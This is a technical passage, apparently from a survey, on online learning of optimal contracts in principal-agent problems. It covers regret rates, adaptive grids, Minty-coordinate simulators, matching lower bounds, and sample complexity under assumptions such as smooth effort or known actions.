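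Suppose the agent either works or shirks, and working raises the chance of success by δ. A principal who never pays for work loses at most δT over T rounds. Testing whether a given share makes the agent work takes about 1/δ² rounds. Even if the principal loses only about δ in each of these rounds, the test costs about 1/δ. When δ = 1/√T, both strategies cost about √T. Over a million rounds, the principal can therefore lose about 1,000 when δ is only 0.001, while a seller facing identical buyers would lose about a dozen. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* proves that no algorithm can avoid regret of order √T against a single fixed type, even if the principal knows everything except the type and may use any bounded contract.

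The benchmark also matters more for contracts than for prices. When a seller offers one good, no menu earns more than the best price, so low regret means the seller loses little revenue. But the best linear contract can fall well short of the best contract, by 0.5 per round in the three-action example. Over a million rounds, a principal who learned the best share immediately would have no regret against linear contracts but would still earn 500,000 less than with the optimal contract. To recover that difference, the principal has to learn a separate payment for each outcome, and in that larger space paying a little more is no longer always safe.

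## Learning a full payment schedule when profit can jump

Suppose there are m possible outcomes, counting the null outcome, and the principal can set a separate payment between 0 and 1 for each. The principal knows the rewards, which also lie between 0 and 1, but not the agents' actions, costs, outcome probabilities or types. In each of T rounds, the principal posts a contract f, a new agent responds, and the principal sees only which outcome occurred.

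Let P(f) be the list of outcome probabilities under contract f, averaged over types, and let r be the list of rewards. Expected profit is then

u(f) = P(f)·(r − f),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. Regret compares the principal's total profit with that of the best single contract in this range. If P changed gradually with f, standard bandit methods would work, but P can jump.

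### Why slopes and nearby contracts mislead

Changing payments slightly and continuing in whichever direction raises profit fails badly with one type and finitely many actions. A small change in payments usually leaves the agent's action unchanged, so the slope of profit reflects only the change in the amount paid.

In the three-action example, a principal who starts with payments of 0, 0 and 3.5 would lower the last payment and see profit rise from 3.08 to 3.5 as that payment approaches 3. Just below 3, the agent switches to action 2 and profit drops to about 2.5. Profit then rises again as pay falls, so the principal continues to 2, where profit is 3. With any further cut, the agent stops working and profit falls to zero. Fitting a continuous curve to the data doesn't solve the problem either. In *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks*, an ordinary neural network fitted to a random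 problem with 1,000 actions and two outcomes leads to the wrong contract.

The other natural approach is to use a grid of payments. Rounding up to the grid is safe for the share in a linear contract but not for separate payments, as the three-action example showed. Whether to round each payment up or down depends on probabilities that the principal doesn't know.

### Adaptive grids for crowdsourcing

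Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan (2014) were the first to study this learning problem, in *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets*. They were interested in platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where a requester posts many similar tasks and can pay a bonus for good work. Their algorithm, AgnosticZooming, starts with the whole space of contracts as one cell and then splits the promising cells into smaller ones.

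The algorithm needs a bound on how much profit can vary within a cell. Ho and colleagues describe a contract by its increments, the extra pay for each step up in quality, and assume that of any two effort levels, one makes every quality target more likely. Larger increments then raise both the expected value of the work and the expected payment, so testing the two extreme corners of a cell is enough. Suppose the expected value is 0.3 and the expected payment 0.1 at the lowest corner, and they are 0.5 and 0.2 at the highest. The expected profit from any contract in the cell is then between 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The algorithm splits a cell when the width of this range, here 0.3, becomes large compared with the sampling error.

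The gain can be substantial. In one of their examples, workers choose high or low effort, and only high effort can produce valuable work. The requester doesn't know this and searches over both a base payment and a bonus. If profit peaks smoothly as the bonus varies, contracts with profit within ε of the best have a bonus within about √ε of the best bonus and a base payment within about ε of zero. Covering these contracts takes about 1/√ε cells of width ε, while covering the whole space takes about 1/ε². Regret over T rounds is then of order T^(3/5), while an ordinary bandit algorithm on a fixed grid cannot guarantee less than T^(3/4). For a million rounds, T^(3/5) is about 4,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000.

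The algorithm searches only among contracts that never pay less for better work, which may exclude the best one. Its performance is measured against the best contract on a chosen list of candidates, and Ho and colleagues could bound how far that candidate falls short of the best possible contract only in simple cases.

### Searching along lines towards the rewards

*The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* closed both gaps with the method used to repair ε-IC contracts, which gives the agent a small share α of the principal's margin. The repaired contract f + α(r − f) lies on the straight line from f to r. A small step along this line never lowers profit by much, even if a small step in another direction would lower it a lot.

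The principal doesn't know the best contract, so the posted one will usually miss the line by some amount h. The loss is then at most of order α + h/α. To keep it near ε, the principal can take a step of about ε along the line but must stay within about ε² of it sideways. The grid in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* therefore consists of lines that run out from r in many directions. The lines are about ε² apart and the points on each line about ε apart, which makes

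K = ε^(−2(m−1)) · ε^(−1) = ε^(−(2m−1))

contracts. Balancing the search loss √(TK) against the grid loss Tε, as with a grid of prices, gives ε = T^(−1/(2m+1)) and regret of order T^(1−1/(2m+1)), or T^(4/5) with two outcomes. This was the first bound to allow any actions, any types and any payments between 0 and 1.

A plain grid can also work, although the paper rejects it because its error can be arbitrarily large. The error can be that large at the grid point nearest to the best contract, but some other grid point must do better. If the spacing is ε² in every direction, rounding the repaired contract to the nearest grid point loses only about ε. This grid has ε^(−2m) points and gives regret of order T^(1−1/(2m+2)), slightly worse than the grid of lines. Both exponents are high because keeping the loss to about ε requires a spacing of ε² in most directions.

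### Payment differences and revealed preference

In September 2026, Ai and colleagues found the best possible rate, T^(m/(m+1)) up to logarithmic factors. Their first step removes a dimension. Adding the same amount to every payment, including the one for the null outcome, doesn't change how the agent ranks actions, so only the m − 1 independent differences between the m payments affect incentives. The principal can save money by subtracting the smallest payment from all of them.

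An agent who is indifferent between two actions might choose one before the subtraction and the other after it, so Ai and colleagues also move the contract a vanishingly small distance towards the rewards.

The second step is an inequality that holds for any two contracts f and g:

(P(f) − P(g))·(f − g) ≥ 0.

The proof follows the earlier one that a higher share never lowers the expected reward. If one type chooses an action with outcome probabilities p and cost c under f, and one with p′ and c′ under g, then

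p·f − c ≥ p′·f − c′ and p′·g − c′ ≥ p·g − c.

Adding these inequalities cancels the costs and leaves (p − p′)·(f − g) ≥ 0. Averaging over types gives the result. Economists call this a revealed preference argument, because it uses only the fact that the agent chose one action when the other was available.

The inequality implies that outcomes whose payments rise become more likely on balance, but it doesn't limit how much more likely. When the top payment in the three-action example rises from 2.99 to 3, the probability of the top outcome jumps by 1/3, so the left side of the inequality is 0.01/3.

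### A coordinate without jumps

Let x be the list of m − 1 payment differences, measured from the last outcome, and let Q(x) be the probabilities of the other m − 1 outcomes under the corresponding contract. Ai and colleagues add the two lists to get

z = x + Q(x).

They call z a Minty coordinate, after the mathematician George Minty, who studied inequalities of this type in the 1960s.

In a small example, a task is worth 1 if it succeeds. It succeeds with probability 0.2 if the agent idles and 0.7 if the agent works. Working costs the agent 0.2, so the agent works if the bonus for success is at least 0.4.

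| bonus x | probability of success Q(x) | z = x + Q(x) | profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.300 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.14 |
| 0.399 | 0.2 | 0.599 | 0.12 |
| 0.400 | 0.7 | 1.100 | 0.42 |
| 0.500 | 0.7 | 1.200 | 0.35 |

Bonuses of 0.399 and 0.400 are almost the same but earn very different profits. Their values of z are 0.501 apart, so a grid in z separates them. The jump in profit has become a gap in z, and no contract has a value of z between 0.6 and 1.1.

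This works in general because of the inequality. For two lists of payment differences x and y, the squared distance between their coordinates is

|z(x) − z(y)|² = |x − y|² + |Q(x) − Q(y)|² + 2(Q(x) − Q(y))·(x − y).

The last term is never negative, by revealed preference. Two contracts with close coordinates must therefore have similar payments and induce similar outcome probabilities. Profit depends only on the payments and these probabilities, so it changes by at most a constant times the change in z.

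### A simulator at every grid point

The principal can now lay a grid over z instead of over payments. Each entry of z lies between −1 and 2, so a grid with spacing of about ε has about ε^(−(m−1)) points. But the principal doesn't know Q, so she can't tell from a grid point which contract to offer. Ai and colleagues give each grid point its own procedure for finding the contract. They call this procedure a simulator, although it posts real contracts to real agents.

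With two outcomes, the simulator sets the next bonus to z minus the share of its own offers that have succeeded so far, apart from the limits on payments and a small correction in early rounds. If the task succeeds more often than the current bonus implies, the bonus falls. A higher bonus never makes success less likely, so x + Q(x) rises with x, and the adjustments move the bonus towards the value at which x + Q(x) equals z. With more outcomes, the simulator does the same for each payment difference, using the frequency of the corresponding outcome.

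In the example, the best contract has z = 1.1. Suppose the nearest grid point is 1.08, which lies in the gap, so no bonus fits it exactly. When the bonus is below 0.4, the agent idles, successes are rare and the simulator raises the bonus. When the bonus is 0.4 or higher, successes are slightly too frequent and the simulator lowers it. The bonus settles around 0.4, and the long-run success rate must be 1.08 − 0.4 = 0.68. The agent therefore works in 96% of the rounds, and average profit is about 0.408, only 0.012 below the best. A grid point of 1.12 would lead to a bonus of 0.42 and a profit of 0.406. A grid error of 0.02 in either direction thus lowers profit only slightly, whereas fixing the bonus at 0.38 would lower it by 0.30 per round.

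Ai and colleagues prove that if a simulator's grid point is a distance d from the best contract's coordinate, the simulator loses at most about Nd + √N over its first N offers, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound holds for every N, which matters because the principal doesn't know in advance how often each simulator will be used.

A master rule selects the simulator with the highest sum of average profit so far and an allowance for uncertainty. The allowance shrinks as a simulator makes more offers. The selected simulator posts the next contract, while the others pause and keep their current contracts. Ordinary bandit algorithms are designed for options with fixed average payoffs, but a simulator's payoff changes as it adjusts its contract. The allowance therefore covers this adjustment as well as sampling noise.

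### Balancing the two losses

With K simulators, total regret is at most of order

Tε + √(TK) + K.

The first term comes from the spacing of the grid, the second from dividing the rounds among simulators, and the third from trying each one at least once. Since K is about ε^(−(m−1)), the first two terms are equal when

Tε = √(T · ε^(−(m−1))), which gives ε = T^(−1/(m+1)).

Regret is then of order T^(m/(m+1)), and the third term is smaller. With two outcomes the rate is T^(2/3), the same as for linear contracts, as expected, since a single bonus then determines the agent's incentives.

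The table compares the exponents for the grid of lines with the new exponents. The last two columns give the number of rounds needed for average regret per round to fall to 0.1, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| outcomes m | earlier exponent | new exponent | rounds, earlier | rounds, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 10⁵ | 10³ |
| 3 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 10⁷ | 10⁴ |
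| 5 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 10¹¹ | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 20/21 = 0.95 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 10²¹ | 10¹¹ |

The exponents for ten outcomes look similar, but the number of rounds falls by a factor of ten billion, to a hundred billion, which is still more contracts than most principals will ever post.

### Why no method can do better

The matching lower bound extends the pricing example in which one of 100 narrow ranges was slightly better than the rest. Ai and colleagues consider an agent who chooses an effort level for each of m − 1 valuable outcomes. The agent raises the effort level for an outcome by one each time the payment for that outcome, minus the null payment, rises by ε. Each step makes the outcome just likely enough to offset the principal's smaller margin. Many contracts therefore tie for the best profit, and no contract earns more than 1/2.

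If the agent's cost for one combination of effort levels falls by an amount of order ε², the agent will choose that combination at slightly lower pay. The principal can then earn about ε more than 1/2, but only with contracts in one small region. The reduction could apply to any of about ε^(−(m−1)) combinations, and their regions don't overlap. The principal learns nothing about the reduction from contracts outside the right region. Inside it, the reduction changes the outcome probabilities by about ε, which takes about 1/ε² rounds to detect.

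Searching all the regions therefore takes about ε^(−(m+1)) rounds. If T is no larger than that, the principal will often miss the right region and lose about ε per round. Setting ε = T^(−1/(m+1)) gives a total loss of order T^(m/(m+1)), which matches the upper bound. With three outcomes and a million rounds, there are about 1,000 regions, and each needs about 1,000 visits.

### A conflict over how to count outcomes

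*The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* also contains a lower bound, T^(1−1/(m+2)), which appears to contradict this result. With two outcomes, the bound would be T^(3/4), so no algorithm could achieve T^(2/3). The 2026 survey by Dütting and colleagues repeats the bound and defines m as the total number of outcomes.

Most of the conflict comes from two ways of counting outcomes. The main text of *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* uses m for the number of all outcomes, but the proof in its appendix uses m for the number of valuable outcomes and adds a null outcome. The paper's comparison with linear contracts follows the appendix, since it obtains T^(2/3) by setting m = 1 for a task with two outcomes, success and failure. To make m count all outcomes, we replace m by m − 1, and the exponent becomes 1 − 1/(m+1), which equals m/(m+1).

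Recounting doesn't repair the proof, however, because the original argument treats the region of the discounted action as a box, as Ai and colleagues point out. This would mean that the principal could lower the payment for every valuable outcome at once and still induce that action. At the lowest corner of the box, the agent loses as much from each lower payment as it gains from the whole discount. With three outcomes there are two such losses and only one discount, so the agent prefers a different action. The argument is sound for two outcomes, where there is only one payment to lower. Ai and colleagues instead define the region by the sum of the losses, which gives a valid proof for any number of outcomes.

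The survey describes the regret of general contracts as "essentially linear", meaning that the principal hardly learns. With the correction, that description is fair for ten outcomes but too pessimistic for three, where average regret falls like T^(−1/4).

### More actions or more outcomes

The new algorithm does not refer to the agent's actions, so it works equally well with three actions or a continuum. The hard examples have finitely many actions and a single type. An infinite set of actions therefore does not worsen the worst-case rate, but each additional outcome, such as another level in a performance rating, does.

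Learning can still be faster when the agent has few actions, because the hard examples need more actions as T grows. With three outcomes and a million rounds, they need on the order of 1,000 actions. For a constant number of actions, Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Contracts*, achieve regret of order T^(4/5), where the exponent is smaller than m/(m+1) if there are more than four outcomes. With only two actions, *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* obtains regret of order T^(2/3) for any number of outcomes, because the search reduces to a single number, the difference in expected pay between the two actions. Extra outcomes slow learning only if the agent has enough actions to respond differently to many combinations of payments.

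A principal can also choose how many outcomes to distinguish. A platform might record customer ratings on a ten-point scale but pay according to three categories. The best contract with ten categories is at least as profitable as the best with three, but finding it can take far longer. Ai and colleagues quantify only the cost of learning, since the benefit of finer categories depends on the application. For a short horizon, it is probably sensible to merge categories that are worth the same to the principal, unless the finer distinctions are very informative about effort.

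### Limits of the new algorithm

The algorithm is hard to use with more than a few outcomes. For five outcomes and a million rounds, the balance above gives ε = 0.1. The published grid then has 60 points along each of four axes, or nearly 13 million simulators. The master rule tries every simulator once before it repeats any, and each one begins by offering no pay. The principal would therefore offer no pay in any of the million rounds. A coarser grid avoids this but is less accurate.

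Even with three outcomes, the guarantee is very weak over a million rounds. One of the logarithmic factors in the theorem is above 100,000, so the bound on regret is far larger than the most the principal could lose. The algorithm may do better than its bound, but the theorem mainly shows how regret grows over very long horizons.

The principal must also observe which outcome occurred, not just the resulting profit. A reward of 0.8 with a payment of 0.5 yields the same profit as a reward of 0.3 with no payment, but a simulator has to adjust its contract differently in the two cases. This requirement is mild in practice, since the principal needs to know the outcome to pay the agent. Richer feedback would speed up learning considerably. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025) studies a model in which the principal can work out afterwards how the agent would have responded to any contract.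 In this model, regret grows like √T times a term for the complexity of the set of contracts.

An agent who is indifferent between two actions must also make the same choice every time the same contract is offered, whether that choice favours or disfavours the principal. If the choice could depend on earlier rounds, the simulators would be tracking outcome probabilities that could change even when the contract did not.

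The benchmark excludes menus and any payment above 1. A contract without this cap may earn more by making a larger payment for a rare outcome that is strong evidence of effort.

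## Assumptions that make contracts easier to learn

With ten outcomes, even the best possible algorithm may need about a hundred billion rounds before its average regret falls to 0.1. The examples used to establish that rate involve agents who maximize their own utility but otherwise respond to pay almost arbitrarily. Real agents are usually more predictable. Effort may have diminishing returns, there may be only a few ways to do the job, or the principal may already know how effort affects results and be unsure only about the cost of effort. Each of these speeds up learning, though some help less than one might expect.

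### Effort that responds smoothly

The condition that Zuo gives for a single peak also helps with learning, even if agents differ. To state it exactly, let Gⱼ(a) be the probability that effort a leads to outcome j or a better one. Under a contract that never pays less for a better outcome, with a bonus Δⱼ ≥ 0 for reaching level j, the agent's expected utility is

Σⱼ ΔⱼGⱼ(a) − c(a).

Suppose that Gⱼ″ is at most μ and c″ is at least λ, with 0 ≤ μ < λ. If no payment exceeds 1, the bonuses add up to at most 1, and the second derivative of the agent's utility is at most μ − λ, which is negative. The agent's utility therefore has a single peak under every such contract. Rogerson's convexity condition is the case μ = 0. With payments up to B, the same argument requires Bμ < λ, so a higher cap makes the condition harder to satisfy.

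Normally distributed performance violates Rogerson's condition but can satisfy this one. Suppose performance has mean a and standard deviation σ, and the outcome is a grade based on it. Then Gⱼ″ is at most about 0.24/σ², so with a cost of a²/2 the condition holds if σ is above about 0.5. Noise helps because a precise performance standard makes an agent jump from giving up to working just hard enough to pass.

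Zuo also assumes that the slopes of the Gⱼ are at most L. If the payments change by x in total, the agent's effort then changes by at most 2Lx/(λ − μ), and profit by at most

(4L²/(λ − μ) + 2)·x.

In the success-or-failure task with cost a²/2, the factor is 6 with μ = 0 and would be 42 with μ = 0.9. Profit is Lipschitz in either case, so the principal can use a standard bandit algorithm for Lipschitz functions. Such algorithms exist both for types drawn from a fixed distribution and for types that arrive in an arbitrary order.

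Regret is of order T^((z+1)/(z+2)), where the zooming dimension z measures how many contracts are nearly as good as the best one. Covering all contracts within ε of the best profit takes about ε^(−z) cells of width ε. Only m − 1 payment differences matter, so z is at most m − 1. When z = m − 1, regret is of order T^(m/(m+1)), the same worst-case rate that Ai and colleagues achieve without assuming smoothness.

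The exponent improves only if profit also falls quickly enough away from its peak. If profit falls quadratically in every direction, z is (m − 1)/2 and regret is of order T^((m+1)/(m+3)). If we ignore constants, average regret with ten outcomes then falls to 0.1 after about three million rounds instead of a hundred billion.

### Finding a general contract by posting linear ones

The principal doesn't need to search the space of contracts if all agents are identical and the principal can work out their costs. In the three-action example, a principal who tries different shares sees an expected reward of 0 below a share of 1/4, 4 between 1/4 and 1/2, and 6 above 1/2. The agent changes actions at 1/4 and 1/2 and is indifferent at each of these shares, so the second action must cost 1/4 × 4 = 1 more than the first, and the third must cost 1/2 × 2 = 1 more than the second. The outcome frequencies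 in each range of shares give the outcome probabilities for each action. The principal can then solve the linear programs to find the optimal contract, which pays only for the top outcome, without having tried any similar contract.

Zuo applies the same idea to continuous effort. Let r(a) be the expected reward from effort a, and let a and a′ be the agent's best responses to shares β and β′, with β > β′. Incentive compatibility at the two shares gives

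β′[r(a) − r(a′)] ≤ c(a) − c(a′) ≤ β[r(a) − r(a′)].

Adding these bounds along a grid of shares gives upper and lower estimates of the cost of each effort. With cost a²/2 and shares of 0, 0.1, …, 0.5, the cost of the effort chosen at share 0.5 must lie between 0.10 and 0.15. The true cost is 0.125, and a finer grid narrows the range. The principal never observes the agent's action, but the contract depends only on costs and outcome probabilities.

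The method can miss an action that is never the best response to any share, even though some other contract might induce it profitably. Zuo rules this out by assuming diminishing returns, meaning that expected reward is concave in effort and the marginal cost of effort rises at a rate of at least λ. Effort then rises continuously with the share, and each effort level worth considering is the best response to some share. That share may be above 1, in which case the principal loses money while learning.

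If neighbouring shares are about η apart, there are about 1/η of them, and estimating the probabilities at each one to within η takes about 1/η² rounds, or about 1/η³ rounds in total. The linear programs then give a contract that is incentive compatible up to an error proportional to η. Giving the agent a small share of the margin corrects this error but lowers profit by about √η. To get within ε of the best profit, the principal therefore needs η to be about ε², which takes about 1/ε⁶ rounds. This number doesn't depend on how many outcomes there are, because a given sample estimates all the cumulative probabilities equally well regardless, and the errors stay small because the bonuses add up to at most 1.

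The constants in Zuo's bound are large, however. The bound on the final loss is 6η + 10√η, so guaranteeing a loss of 0.1 takes over a trillion rounds. The assumption that agents are identical is also strong. If types differ, the responses to each share are averages over types, and the cost curve they imply may poorly predict behaviour under other contracts.

In *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) solve a similar problem with different experiments. They assume that costlier actions make the agent more likely to reach every quality level, with diminishing returns. The principal offers a fixed payment w for any outcome at or above a given level. The agent then increases effort until another unit of cost would raise the chance of reaching that level by only 1/w. By varying w, the principal learns how this chance depends on cost, and then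 repeats the process for each level.

The principal learns little from these experiments about very low-cost actions. It therefore computes the best contract for the estimated model and tries it. If the contract earns much less than predicted, the agent must have taken an action missing from the model, so the principal adds that action and recomputes the contract. Chen and colleagues prove that this can happen only a limited number of times. The total number of rounds is of order m¹¹/ε²⁰, which is polynomial but far too large to be practical.

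Zuo describes the assumptions behind the linear method as much milder, which is true in one respect, because only the expected reward has to be concave, not the chance of reaching every level. But Chen and colleagues need no derivatives and allow finite as well as infinite sets of actions. They also measure their method against all contracts with payments up to the cap, while Zuo considers only those that never pay less for better results.

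Suppose an algorithm finds a contract within ε of the best in about 1/εᵏ rounds. A principal who runs it first and then uses the resulting contract for the remaining rounds can keep regret over T rounds to order T^(k/(k+1)). This bound is T^(6/7) for Zuo's method and T^(20/21) for Chen and colleagues' method. Zuo's bound is better than the worst-case rate only when there are more than six outcomes, and Chen and colleagues' only when there are more than 20.

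### A map of the agent's choices

If the agent has only n actions, flat borders separate the contracts that induce different actions, because the expected payments for any two actions differ by a linear function of the payments. A principal who finds these borders knows how the agent would respond to every contract and doesn't need to test a grid of contracts. The T^(4/5) algorithm of Bacchiocchi and colleagues finds these borders approximately for a single fixed agent whose actions and costs are all unknown.

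The algorithm starts by treating the whole space as the region of the first action it finds, then tests the corners. It posts the contract at a corner many times and compares the outcome frequencies with those it has already recorded. The corner belongs to the region if they match. Otherwise, the algorithm uses binary search along a line between two contracts to find the border, cuts off everything beyond it, and tests the new corners. Once all the corners match, every contract between them must induce the same action.

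Two actions with similar outcome probabilities can be impossible to tell apart, so the algorithm groups them together. It redraws the map whenever it discovers a new group or merges existing ones, which happens at most 2n times. Because the algorithm can confuse similar actions, the final contract is only approximately incentive compatible, but sharing some of the principal's margin with the agent corrects this.

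With five outcomes, a region has at most 126 corners if the agent has three actions and 4,368 if it has ten. For a fixed number of actions, the number of corners grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes. With m outcomes and n actions, the algorithm needs on the order of mⁿ/ρ⁴ rounds, times further polynomial factors, to find a contract within ρ of the best. This gives regret of order mⁿ·T^(4/5) over T rounds.

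The guarantee is weak over realistic horizons. With three actions and five outcomes, mⁿ·T^(4/5) is larger than T until about 30 billion rounds. The algorithm may also have to pay up to m times the cap, because it searches a larger space that has fewer corners than the cube of allowed contracts. Because n is in the exponent, the algorithm suits an agent who chooses between a few clearly different options, such as two or three suppliers, but not one whose continuous effort is approximated by 100 levels.

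### When only the agents' costs are unknown

A platform may know from earlier tests how careful and careless work affect quality, but not how much each worker minds the effort of being careful. Bernasconi and colleagues study this case with one-dimensional types. The principal knows each action's outcome probabilities and the effort it takes, but not the distribution of types.

If there were only two types, the principal could work out in advance what each contract earns from each type. Suppose a contract earns 0.3 from one type and 0.1 from the other, and its average profit is 0.25. Three quarters of the agents must belong to the first type, which also determines the average profit of every other contract. In general, expected profit is linear in the types' unknown shares, so testing one contract gives information about all of them. Computer scientists call this a linear bandit problem.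 Its difficulty depends mainly on the number of types, and the number of contracts affects regret only through a logarithm.

For a continuum of costs, Bernasconi and colleagues return to their grid of types, spaced δ apart. With n actions and a density of at most b, the grid's profit estimates are off by at most 2bnδ, so the problem is almost linear. They then use an algorithm that tolerates small departures from linearity. With 1/δ types, regret is of order

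√(T/δ) + bnδT/√δ.

Setting δ = 1/√T makes both terms grow like T^(3/4). For a million rounds, this means 1,000 representative types.

The density matters because the principal has to learn from profits. In the earlier job example, all agents have a cost of 0.46, but the grid puts them at 0.45. The model therefore predicts that an offer of 0.455 earns 0.545, when in fact every agent refuses it. A learning algorithm would wrongly estimate that few agents have costs near 0.45. If the density is bounded, only a few agents can be close enough to a switching point to cause such errors.

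A bounded density is plausible for a large and varied workforce, but not for a market where most agents use the same equipment at the same cost. The algorithm is also impractical to run because its list of candidate contracts grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Bernasconi and colleagues note that their hardness result for computing contracts largely rules out an efficient replacement. Their T^(3/4) bound therefore concerns how much information the principal needs. It improves on the worst-case exponent when there are more than three outcomes.

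### Two known actions

If the agent can only work or shirk, a density bound is unnecessary. In *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, the principal searches over the gap between the expected payments for working and for shirking, and uses a linear program to find the cheapest contract for each gap. The agent works if their cost of working is at most the gap.

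The table adapts an example from the paper. Paying for an outcome widens the gap in proportion to how much more likely the outcome is when the agent works. The last row gives a working agent's expected pay per unit of gap.

| reward | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| probability if working | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| probability if shirking | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| expected pay per unit of gap | – | 1 | 2 | 5 |

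The principal first pays for the outcome worth 0.5, which only working can produce. At the cap of 1, this payment creates a gap of 0.1. To widen the gap further, the principal has to pay for the outcome worth 0.8, which costs twice as much per unit of gap, and finally for the one worth 1. If working barely changes an outcome's probability, the cost per unit can be arbitrarily high, so a grid of evenly spaced gaps could miss the best contract by a wide margin.

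Spacing the grid evenly in expected pay solves this problem. With steps of 0.08, the gaps in this example are 0, 0.08, 0.13, 0.17, 0.204, 0.22 and 0.23. The principal never wants a larger gap, because working adds only 0.23 to the expected reward. If the principal moves up to the next grid point, every agent who would have worked still works, and the move costs at most one step in pay. Since expected pay lies between 0 and 1, steps of size ε need only about 1/ε contracts. A standard bandit algorithm then has regret of order T^(2/3) for any number of outcomes and any sequence of types, and no algorithm can do better in general.

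If all agents have the same unknown cost, regret over T rounds falls to order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The principal tests the midpoint of the range of possible costs by posting the cheapest contract that would make an agent with that cost work, then checks whether the outcomes look like the agent worked or shirked. Each test halves the range, and about 20 halvings are enough for a million rounds. The principal then gives the agent some of the margin, so that a small error in the estimated cost doesn't make the agent shirk.

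This method requires the principal to know both outcome distributions. With three or more actions, several payment gaps matter at once, and it is an open question whether regret can still be independent of the number of outcomes.

### Learning from a sample of agents

Learning is much faster if the principal can find out how each agent in a sample would respond to any contract. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* assumes that the principal sees the full types of a random sample of agents, including their costs and outcome probabilities. The principal can then choose the contract that would have earned the most from the sample, but this contract may fit the sample's peculiarities and do worse with other agents.

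Pseudo-dimension measures that danger. It is the largest number k of agents for whom profit targets can be set so that each of the 2ᵏ possible patterns of hits and misses results from some contract. Under a linear contract, the profit from an agent with n actions is made up of at most n straight pieces as the agent's share varies. Profit can cross the target once within each piece and once at each jump between pieces, so k agents divide the possible shares into at most about 2nk ranges, each with a single pattern. With 1,000 actions, this is too few to produce every pattern for more than 14 agents. The pseudo-dimension of linear contracts grows like log n.

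*Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) states the result in terms of the number of shares at which an agent switches actions. Under some conditions on how tasks interact, this number is far smaller than the number of actions, which is about a billion when the agent can choose any subset of 30 tasks.

For linear contracts, even the logarithm is unnecessary. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, Høgsgaard (2026) proves that on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² agents are enough to estimate the profit from every share to within ε, with probability 1 − δ. Estimating the profit from a single share chosen in advance takes the same order of agents, and no method can reduce the number by more than a constant factor. The proof uses the fact that expected reward never falls as the share rises, so a limited set of shares can represent all the others. The constants still differ greatly. For an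 error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, a standard bound requires 185 agents for one share, while Høgsgaard's theorem requires about 1.5 million for all of them, a figure Høgsgaard did not try to reduce. The theorem covers finite sets of actions, though Høgsgaard expects the argument to extend to infinite ones.

For separate payments between 0 and 1, the sample size is of order (m + ln(1/δ))/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With ten outcomes and an error of 0.1, that is about 1,000 agents, compared with a hundred billion rounds when the principal sees only outcomes. If the principal learns each agent's type after offering a contract, regret is of order √(mT). Most of the difficulty in the worst case therefore comes from the principal not knowing what the agent's actions do, rather than from differences between agents.

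But the comparison understates how much experimentation the sampling model requires, because learning each type in the sample may take many experiments. Høgsgaard's example is a music platform that tests several royalty rates on a small group of musicians before changing the rate for everyone. This is realistic for linear contracts, where the platform only has to know the profit from each share. Learning how each musician would respond to any payment schedule would take much more work. Chen and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, in which past records show both what agents did and what resulted. If the principal also knows the costs of the n actions, about nm/ε⁴ records are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

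If payments have no upper limit, no sample is large enough to learn a good contract, even though the pseudo-dimension is about the same as with a cap. A type too rare to appear in the sample can still determine whether an enormous payment is worthwhile. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for a principal who sees only outcomes.

But capping payments can reduce what the principal earns. Suppose shirking is free and produces a result worth 1 half the time. Working costs the agent 0.3 and always produces a result worth 1. One in ten of these results is outstanding, while shirking never produces an outstanding result. Paying 3 for an outstanding result induces work and earns the principal 0.7. With payments capped at 1, inducing work earns only 0.45, so the principal accepts shirking and earns 0.5. Chen and colleagues show that in other cases the best capped contract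 earns an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum. They also show that the best contract with a cap of 1/q earns as much as the optimum, where q is the smallest positive probability of any outcome under any action.

### Few actions or a continuum of effort?

Economists usually treat effort as a number on an interval, and Zuo argues that this is "possibly the more natural choice" for learning contracts as well. Continuous effort makes first-order conditions available, lets the principal use existing bandit algorithms, and makes assumptions such as diminishing returns easy to state. Zuo objects to the idea, common in computer science, that a small set of actions makes contracts easier to learn.

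The worst-case examples in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* require a number of actions that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, which left open whether an agent with few actions would be easier to learn. Bacchiocchi and colleagues showed that such an agent is easier to learn in the long run. Their result does not assume that actions have a natural order, that costlier actions are better, or that the agent responds smoothly.

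The number of actions doesn't seem to determine how easy a contract is to learn. Any finite example becomes a continuous one if we add intermediate efforts that are too costly to be worth choosing, so a continuum doesn't make learning easier by itself. Zuo's results depend on the shape of the cost and probability curves. Chen and colleagues' algorithm supports this view, since it relies on diminishing returns and works for three actions as well as for a continuum.

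The more natural model depends on the job. Hours and care vary continuously, but a choice between two suppliers is discrete. An agent who divides time among several tasks fits neither model well, because the possible divisions have no single order and are too numerous to list. The principal can also check the data. If outcome frequencies change abruptly between two similar contracts, methods that assume smoothness are unsafe.

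The table compares the guarantees, leaving out logarithmic factors and most constants. "Outcomes" means that the principal sees only which outcome occurred in each round.

| source | actions | types | feedback | main assumption | rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ai and colleagues | any | any distribution | outcomes | none beyond capped payments | T^(m/(m+1)) |
| Zuo | interval | any sequence | outcomes | cost curves more than probabilities | T^((z+1)/(z+2)) |
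| Zuo | interval | identical | outcomes | diminishing returns | 1/ε⁶ rounds, or T^(6/7) |
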